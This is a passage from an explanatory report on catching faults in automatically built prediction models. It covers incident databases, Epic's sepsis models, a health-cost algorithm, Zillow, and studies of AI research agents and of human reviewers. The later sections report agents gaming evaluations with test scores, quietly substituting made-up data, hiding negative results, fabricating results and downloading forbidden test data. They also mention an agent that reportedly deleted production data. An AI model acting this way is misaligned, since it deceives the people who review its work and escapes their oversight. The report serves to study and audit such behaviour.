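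The database's rules normally exclude errors that people catch during testing, so it leaves out most cases in which scrutiny worked. Two of the clearest AutoML faults described earlier were the stock-return forecasts that used future data and the video model that scored 94% only inside its tool. Neither is likely to qualify, because the teams noticed the problem and nobody seems to have been harmed.

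Each incident has a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. No field records how the developer built the model. An AutoML platform could appear among the systems involved, but only if a source named it, and a reporter writing about a rejected borrower would rarely know which software the bank's analysts had used. The guide's list of preferred terms covers chatbots, automated driving systems and AI coding assistants, but not AutoML. Editors are not allowed to guess who developed a system, and one of them told the AI Incident Database that finding out can take a long time.

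### A search that found no AutoML incidents

A web search for "AI Incident Database AutoML incident" returned three of the database's records, about a Waymo collision, Tesla's factory robots, and a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's production data (AI Incident Database's *Report 7027*). No AutoML product appeared in any of the results.

This is weak evidence, because the search did not cover the database's index, its downloadable export, other collections or the names of individual products. A proper count would require searching the full text of every report for "AutoML", "automated machine learning" and names such as DataRobot and Driverless AI, then reading each match to check that such a product built the model that caused the harm. MIT's tracker, which sorts incidents by type and severity of harm, would add no new cases because it uses a language model to classify reports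 from the same database.

All three records are about systems that acted on their own, which is separate from how they were built. A bank could use AutoML to build a model that only advises its loan officers, or write a model by hand and let it reject applicants without human involvement. A news report that "an algorithm decided" something doesn't show whether the algorithm was built automatically.

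### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

Even a thorough search that found no AutoML incidents would say little about how safe AutoML is. Suppose companies are using 10,000 AutoML models, of which 2% have a serious fault. One fault in 100 leads to a published account, and one account in ten names the software that built the model. The expected number of identifiable AutoML incidents is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2

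If the expected number of reports of faulty AutoML models is 0.2, the chance of finding none is about 82% (e^−0.2). If AutoML models were three times as likely to be faulty, the expected number would be 0.6 and the chance of finding none would still be 55%. A count of zero is therefore only weak evidence for a low fault rate over one three times as high.

These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Aviation has much better data. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The equivalent measure for AutoML would be faults per deployed model, but nobody counts deployed models. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without such a denominator.

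The share of faults that reach the public also varies widely. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. They expect it to underrepresent harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration, such as a refused loan. If companies use AutoML mostly for routine internal work, its failures will be especially hard to find.

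Better reporting rules would help. CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends specifying exactly what information reporters must give, and collecting small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. The rules could require reporters to say how the developer built the model. Bank regulators could go further, because US guidance already expects banks to keep a list of their models. Regulators could ask banks to add how each model was built and any faults found in it, which would give them both the number of faults and the number of models. Comparing automated models with manually built ones would still need care if teams reserve manual work for critical projects.

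### Four well-documented models

The published accounts of individual models contain much more detail than a database entry. The table compares four of them. None of the accounts says that an AutoML platform built the model.

| Model | Type of failure | Check that could have found it before use | Who made it public | Time in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Close to leakage, and accuracy varied between hospitals | A silent trial that ignored scores given after treatment began | Researchers at a hospital system that used it | About three years |
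| Epic's second sepsis model | Many false alerts, and accuracy varied between hospitals | A silent trial at each hospital | Researchers at health systems that used it | Three to four years |
| Health-cost algorithm | Fairness | A comparison of scores with patients' illnesses | Academic researchers | Unclear |
| Zillow's house-pricing model | Distribution shift or managers' changes to prices, depending on whose account is right | A test on later sales, but only for changes that had already happened | An investment bank's analysts, then Zillow | Up to three years |

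### Epic's two sepsis models

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US healthcare software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 843 of the stays with alerts, or 12%, involved sepsis.

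Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could perform well by assigning high risk to patients whose doctors were already treating them. The Michigan team removed risk scores made after a clinician had intervened.

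This resembles leakage but does not quite fit the definition. An antibiotic order is already in the database when the model runs, so the model does not use future information. But a warning is of little use to a doctor who has just ordered the treatment. The mortgage model described earlier had a similar problem with its columns for loan age and unpaid balance.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Results also depended on the hospital. Outside tests of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

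A hospital could have found the problem before relying on the model, without access to Epic's code. It could have let the model score patients for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then counted how many cases the model had identified before the doctors did.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before use. The first outside test at several health systems appeared in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and outperformed the old one at every site. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major unexplained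 differences in accuracy.

The second version still has weaknesses. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching that many cases required an alert threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began during that gap.

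Of the four cases, only this one involved anything like automated building at the hospitals themselves. All four health systems had the model adjusted to their own records, so each used a slightly different model, and a good result at one did not guarantee a good result at another. Wong, Currey and colleagues do not describe the adjustment as AutoML, but a bank that lets a platform rebuild its loan model for each region would also need to test the model in each region.

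### The health-cost algorithm

US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. It automatically identified patients with the highest scores as candidates and flagged others for a doctor to consider, but it did not enrol anyone by itself. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

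The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses, because they were less likely to receive treatment. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, at one very high score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients whom the algorithm automatically identified. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

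An ordinary fairness check could easily have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a chart comparing predicted with actual costs for each group would have looked fine. The researchers found the fault only by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which the algorithm was not predicting. The manufacturer could have made the same comparison. It later confirmed the bias independently, using national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that removed most of the bias by one measure.

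Obermeyer and colleagues explain, in an article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that companies usually keep such algorithms private, so outside researchers can document a disparity but not trace its cause. For their own study, they had unusually detailed data about an algorithm in use.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 the US property company Zillow began buying, renovating and reselling houses. On November 2, 2021 it announced that it would stop, citing "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" (Zillow Group, 2021). It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and predicted further losses of $240 million to $265 million. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the previous quarter and sold only 3,032.

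This sounds like distribution shift in a model that nobody was watching closely, but investors who sued the company give a different account, summarised in court orders that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a Supreme Court petition. They allege that offers originally came from an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts. When Zillow fell behind its competitors, they say, managers started raising the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. It also cut contractors' rates, and many of them turned down work, so unrenovated houses piled up.

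The size of the loss does not show which account is right. Just before the closure, Zillow was planning to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The losses came to at most $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or about $32,000 per house. Adding the maximum 7% to a $400,000 offer costs $28,000. The managers' increases could account for most of the loss if nearly every offer was raised that much, or for little of it if few were.

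No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. A trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to review the decision to let investors sue as a group.

Monitoring should have worked better for Zillow than for a bank, because a house can be resold in months. On October 31, 2021, two days before Zillow's announcement, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid.

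If the investors are right, people changed the algorithm's prices and made the losses worse, so Zillow is a poor example of unsupervised automation. Either way, it is not an example of AutoML, because nothing in the court orders suggests that an AutoML platform designed the neural network Zillow used to value houses.

### Faults in hand-built models

Incident reports are better at showing how harm happens than how often it happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm.

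The four accounts describe people choosing outcomes, predictors and prices, so the models were probably mostly hand-built, although none of the companies has published a full history of how it built them. The accounts show that models can be used in hundreds of hospitals, or to spend billions of dollars, despite serious faults that the developer missed or did not correct. A similar fault in an AutoML model would therefore not show that automation had weakened scrutiny.

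In two of the cases, the main fault was the choice of what to predict, which AutoML platforms leave to the user. If the health-cost algorithm's designers had uploaded the same table to a platform and selected the cost column, the platform would have searched for the best predictor of cost, with much the same result. AutoML would have made a difference only if it had changed how long the designers spent thinking about that column, and incident reports do not record this.

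These cases also can't show whether insiders or outsiders catch more faults, because outside researchers publish what they find, while a company that catches a fault in its own model usually just fixes it. Outsiders will have found the faults in most public cases even if insiders catch far more.

The Epic case also shows that publishing a fault does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first sepsis model. Its accuracy varied so much between hospitals that some may have tested it on their own patients and found it worked well enough. But Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

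## Errors that AI research agents make and what they disclose

People using an AutoML platform choose what to predict, but an AI research agent, which plans, codes, runs and reports its own experiments, can make that choice itself. If a bank asks an agent to improve its lending, the agent may decide whether to predict missed payments or money lost, which past loans to test on, and how to measure success. The agent also writes the report for the bank's reviewer and chooses what to include, whereas an AutoML platform's report follows a fixed template.

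### Where test results can enter the loop

Designs differ, but a typical project runs like this:

1. The agent proposes a question or a method.
2. It chooses the data, the metric and the benchmarks, which are standard datasets for comparing methods.
3. It writes the code, including the lines that split the data.
4. It runs the code and reads the scores.
5. It keeps the new version if it looks better than the last one, then returns to an earlier step.
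6. After many rounds, it picks the results to report and writes them up.

The agent should not see test results until step 6, after it has settled on a model. If the code prints test scores next to validation scores at step 4, the agent can favour whatever did well on the test rows at step 5, or go back to step 2 and drop a benchmark that went badly. At step 6 it can report the best of several test scores. All of this can happen even if no test rows enter the training set.

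*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) openly describes a loop in which test scores guide the search. A coding agent edits one file that defines a type of prediction model, runs an evaluation, saves the scores and tries again, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. Its instructions forbid it from stopping to ask a person whether to continue. The scores include test errors on 65 datasets, so those test rows serve as validation data. The researchers treated them as such and made their final comparison on 16 other datasets. If they had reported only the first 65, the "test error" would have been much weaker evidence of performance on new data than readers expect.

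Agents can gain a lot by using test scores to choose what to submit. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on a set of data-science competitions in which agents submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score. This increased their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Repeated use of the validation set also produces the selection optimism described earlier. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that this optimism could in principle become large over many rounds, and examines what keeps it small in ordinary machine-learning research.

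### A test with data no model could have memorised

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. The language models behind such systems were trained on much of the public web, so a good score on a well-known dataset may reflect memorised data. The researchers therefore invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects each sequence of coloured shapes. A rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

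They first tested how the systems choose benchmarks. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to pick four. The list showed a previous best score for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the previous scores, the figure was 79.6%. The researchers had shuffled the list, so taking the first four amounted to choosing at random. If a real list began with the easiest datasets, taking the first four would inflate the results.

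The AI Scientist v2 made 18.0% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could not see the scores, and 47.1% when it could. An agent working for the bank might similarly test its loan model on the region where earlier models did best, and nothing in its report would be false.

To find out whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest that the system had also learned the flipped labels, which it could do only by using the test set.

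Neither system did this in 20 runs each. But in five of its runs, The AI Scientist v2 used smaller samples or made-up data instead of the full datasets. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those runs and 97% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory also replaced the full datasets this way in two runs, to speed up training or prototyping, according to its logs. Neither of its two papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. In the bank's case, a report might describe a test on all of last year's loans when the agent had used only 500 of them or had made up the loan data.

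The third test offered two equally good measures of accuracy, with wrong labels placed so that one would look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other would have looked better. When the colour-based measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure. The choices were arbitrary, which is less serious than cheating, but they still leave a reviewer with a number the bank did not ask for.

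The last test concerned step 5 of the loop, in which a component of each system scores or compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave this component five candidates that ranked the same way in training, validation and testing. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. A component that ignored test scores would make the same choice both times.

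| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

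Each column covers 200 choices. When the worst candidate had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it almost half the time. A person who saw an excellent validation score next to a terrible test score might also hesitate, since one of them could be a mistake. The sensible response would be to look for the mistake, because switching to the candidate with the best test score makes that score useless as a final estimate. The designers of both systems could remove this fault by hiding test scores from the component that chooses between candidates.

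Luo and colleagues did not give the same tasks to human researchers, so their results do not show that people would have done better.

### What an auditor needs to see

Most of these faults are invisible in a finished paper. To measure how much logs and code help to detect them, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults. Half of each set had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged every project twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

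| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags carried almost no information. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. That is a large improvement, but if 10 of the bank's 100 projects were faulty, the auditor would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. It could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it could not approve a model by itself.

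A reviewer therefore needs a log of every run and the data files the agent used, as well as the agent's report and final code. The final code shows how the agent split the data for the model it kept, but only a log that includes the abandoned runs can show that the agent tried 40 models and looked at the test score each time. The data files are necessary because a made-up dataset can have the same name as the real one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an agent has produced.

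*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% came with public code but only 38% came with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. For most of the systems, outsiders therefore cannot see what happened when the code ran.

A complete record can still be hard to use. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the reports of each of three agents and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked a newer language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to find the altered claims. One of the agents was their own system, which files every query with its report and a copy of the code. With those records, GPT-5.6-Sol had an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means finding every altered claim with no false alarms. With only that agent's report, it scored 0.268.

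Another agent had left its logs, code and figures in one unstructured folder. One altered report on its work omitted a warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose its model and to calculate the final score. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the folder but scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues tested their own design. They measured whether a report matched its record, not whether the work was sound, so an accurate report on a model with data leakage would pass.

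### Whether newer agents make the same errors

Tests from 2026 suggest that most of the faults found in 2025 persist, but none repeats Luo and colleagues' experiments, so none directly measures the change. The tests also do not show whether agents still choose the first benchmarks on a list.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight agents, including agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI judge then searched each agent's logs, code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge found 81% of the failures that human experts had labelled, and 85% of the judge's labels were correct.

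The judge found shortcuts, such as validation that could not fail, in 69% of the 800 runs. It also found that in 68% of runs the agent had replaced the required metric with one that was easier to satisfy, and in 78% it had overclaimed or hidden negative results. The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. The agent has often written down what is wrong, which at least gives a reviewer somewhere to start.

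Agents based on stronger models fabricated results less often. The Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agents each did so in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for the Qwen3.7-Max agent. The total number of failures per run varied much less, from about 14 for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen. Fei and colleagues did not apply the same 45 labels to human research, though some would presumably fit it too.

Two of their cases show how an agent can disclose a shortcut where few people will read about it. One task was to learn from data how to solve certain equations. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution to one of them, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data. The other task was to search for a good design for correcting errors in quantum computers, but the agent's program returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting that the evaluation never changed.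 A comment in the code explained this plainly, but anyone who looked only at the score would have missed it.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) studied how much an agent's answer varies from run to run. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times, with small changes that should not matter, such as new column names or a hint about the expected answer. It also analysed 100 versions in which the researchers shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between them.

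A "yes" counted as well supported if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 and the answers differed enough from those on the shuffled data. Five datasets met both conditions. In another five, the average was below 50, so the agent usually leaned towards "no". In the remaining dataset, the average was 55.8, but the answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data.

The agent's average answers were therefore fairly sensible. Relying on one run is risky, however, because the agent answered "yes" at least once on each of the 11 datasets. If an agent answers "yes" in 20% of its runs on a question whose true answer is no, someone who runs it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one polished report with the wrong answer (1 − 0.8⁵), and extra runs cost little.

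When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had sometimes misunderstood statistical significance and at other times tried several statistical tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking for a confidence estimate did not help much. A second agent read each analysis and predicted how often a rerun would give a more positive answer, but its predictions had a correlation with the actual frequency of only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

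Rewolinski and colleagues compared the agent's analyses with human ones on one dataset. Earlier researchers had asked 29 teams of analysts whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's leaned towards "yes", and the human answers were more spread out. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that much of the instability in results comes from the ambiguity of data analysis, which also affects people.

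Agents are also less likely to report that a result can't be reproduced when their instructions push them to confirm it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks in which missing data or code made reproduction impossible. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Code correctly reported this every time and Codex 90% of the time. When the instructions pushed for confirmation, Claude Code's rate fell to 70% and Codex's to 60%.

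Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AppSci-Bench*, where models built AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices while simulated customers pressured the models. The models held their position in five of seven cases when a customer merely doubted a design choice, but gave in all six times when a customer suggested skipping validation. A hurried bank manager could easily make the same suggestion. The counts are small because each task had only one such conversation.

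The tests the models wrote for themselves were too easy. Most had only a handful of cases, and 65% of the builds scored nearly perfectly on their own tests. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on held-out cases rose by 3.2. Scores on the models' own tests usually moved in the right direction, so they were a fairly good indication of whether a change had helped, but not of how much.

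The most reassuring result from 2025, that neither system trained on test data, may not hold for agents with internet access. Queen and colleagues had to exclude another system, Kosmos, from one comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the web. Their own agent downloaded held-out test data against their instructions. They learned this when an auditing agent traced a file of stored predictions back to the download. They restored the project to an earlier point, blocked the web addresses involved and continued. A reviewer who saw only the final report and its excellent score would have had little reason to look for that file.

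### Automatic checks on agents

Some developers build a check into the loop itself. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent that writes machine-learning code and repeatedly rewrites whichever part affects the validation score most. They noticed that its scripts sometimes used the test data improperly, for example by calculating averages from it to fill in missing values. They therefore added a leakage checker, which works before each script runs:

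1. It extracts the part of the script that prepares the data.
2. A language model reads that part and looks for leaks.
3. If it finds one, it writes a corrected version.
4. The corrected version replaces the original, and the script runs.

Leaks are corrected before scoring, so a leak that the checker detects cannot inflate a version's score and get that version selected. Like the code analyser described earlier, the checker would probably miss the bank's collections column. It also repairs faults without anyone having to know about them, as a platform does when it silently drops a column.

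AppSci-Bench also uses people to check for leaks. Before any scored run, a program searches everything the agent could see for signs that evaluation material has reached it. Such a leak differs from one between training and test rows, but it would inflate scores in the same way. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately made the search oversensitive, and people who read its 348 hits across seven tasks found no real leaks. For example, the search flagged the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had made up themselves.

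At three minutes per hit, reading all the hits would take about 17 hours. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many people will use, but if a bank ran such a search on every project, people would soon start ignoring the warnings. The result also doesn't show how many leaks the search would miss, because the search looks for known phrases and nobody reports having planted a leak to test it. AppSci-Bench's stronger protection is to shut down the agent's workspace before starting the system that holds the full evaluation data.

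*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model and forbids them to train it on the benchmark's test data. If an AI judge detects a violation, the agent gets the original model's score, but undetected cheating can still raise an agent's score.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes checking an agent through "selective replay", in which the agent repeats its work on many random portions of the data. Researchers can then estimate how strongly the agent tends to choose an analysis because the result looks good, and correct the reported result. The paper argues that this correction is necessary because an agent's own caution, though useful, cannot provide a statistical guarantee.

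Rewolinski and colleagues' shuffling test is simpler, and a bank could use it without reading any code. The full version takes 200 runs per question, although most of their classifications on the real data stopped changing within five runs. The test can detect an agent that finds patterns in noise, but it would miss the bank's original fault. Shuffling breaks every link in the data, including the one between collections calls and default. The agent would find nothing in the shuffled loans and a very strong pattern in the real ones, so the leaking model would pass.

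## How well people review the work of AI agents

If automatic checks would pass the bank's leaking model, a person has to catch the leak. Several recent studies measured how well people catch faults in an agent's work. Most used programming or web research tasks instead of predictive models, so the researchers knew the right answer.

### Checking the code and missing the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For another two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. For the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. The researchers told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

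Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, which were hard to miss because the code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in.

Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
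| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

Multiplying the chances of making a relevant check, finding the fault and acting on it gives

40/71 × 30/40 × 26/30 ≈ 0.56 × 0.75 × 0.87 ≈ 0.37

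The biggest loss came at the first factor, because people checked the work but often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the brief would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

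The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, compared with only 8% for a defect that made the code merge two classes if one began the moment the other ended.

Participants were much more confident than their results justified. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

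Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave high ratings were not measurably more thorough than others.

People also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time presumably went into fixing it. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on those tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their keyboard activity could mistake careful work for idleness. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect.

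Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of model review, delegating more work to agents is unlikely, by itself, to make a bank's analysts better at finding faults.

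A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Research on complacency would predict this, but the second figure comes from just six people.

Feedback may have had a more useful effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round they were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the requirements, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement, but the result suggests that a bank that plants faults in models sent for review should also tell its reviewers which ones they missed.

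Nobody in the experiment wrote the same code by hand or reviewed a colleague's, so the results do not show that using an agent made people worse at finding defects. A programmer working alone might also have forgotten about refunds.

### Warnings that come with a fix

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, studied work much closer to the bank's. They asked 15 people to have an agent build predictive models, for example to forecast demand or identify customers likely to cancel a subscription. Each person did two tasks, with 30 minutes for each, and worked in one of three conditions:

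- **Raw logs.** Participants saw the agent's code edits, reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages, and could reply in a chat. They got no explicit warnings about possible mistakes.
- **DiLLS.** An interface modelled on an earlier tool of that name summarised the agent's behaviour in three layers, from broad activities down to single operations. It also warned about suspicious steps. To inspect or change a step, participants had to work out the context themselves and open a separate editor.
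- **MUSE.** The researchers' own interface described each stage of the data work at five levels of detail, from a title down to the full code. It used the same method to detect suspicious steps, but participants could ask for an explanation of each warning and choose from suggested repairs. They could also drag a step into the chat to ask about it, or have the tool write a script to verify a result.

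A task counted as a success if the participant had a working model within the time limit and the researchers found no mistakes in how the agent prepared the data or chose, trained and evaluated the model. Participants succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks with raw logs, and in 9 of 10 with each of the other two interfaces.

That looks like a large benefit, but with ten tasks in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. All seven failed tasks also lasted the full 30 minutes, so the raw logs may have slowed people down more than they led them to accept bad models.

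Participants who used MUSE succeeded as often as those who used DiLLS but were far more confident, with an average rating of 5.8 compared with 2.6. Those who used raw logs failed half their tasks, yet their average confidence rating of 4.2 was also higher than the DiLLS group's.

The detector raised 39 warnings in the DiLLS condition and 36 in the MUSE condition. DiLLS participants fixed about 4 of theirs (an average of 0.8 each), and MUSE participants fixed about 14 (2.8 each). People are much more likely to act on a warning if they can do so with a click instead of a search through code. However, the DiLLS group succeeded in nine of ten tasks while leaving most warnings unresolved, so many of the warnings probably concerned harmless steps.

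MUSE users also acted more on some kinds of warning than others. They asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as one that the agent had evaluated its model on a single split of the data, a problem with a standard remedy. Warnings that required knowledge of the subject or of what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question. Yet more than half of all warnings concerned unverified assumptions about how the data was organised.

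The bank's collections column belongs in this neglected group. An interface can include a button for dropping the column, but reviewers need knowledge from outside the interface to decide whether to use it.

Each participant used a weaker language model for one task and a stronger one for the other, without being told which was which. The weaker one set off 27% more warnings, but the researchers found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the two apart. Reviewers who can't tell how error-prone an agent is have no sound basis for adjusting how much they check.

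### A faster review that caught no more errors

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them better reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged four answers with a display much like the agent's usual one, which lists its actions beside screenshots, and four with a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence.

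| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

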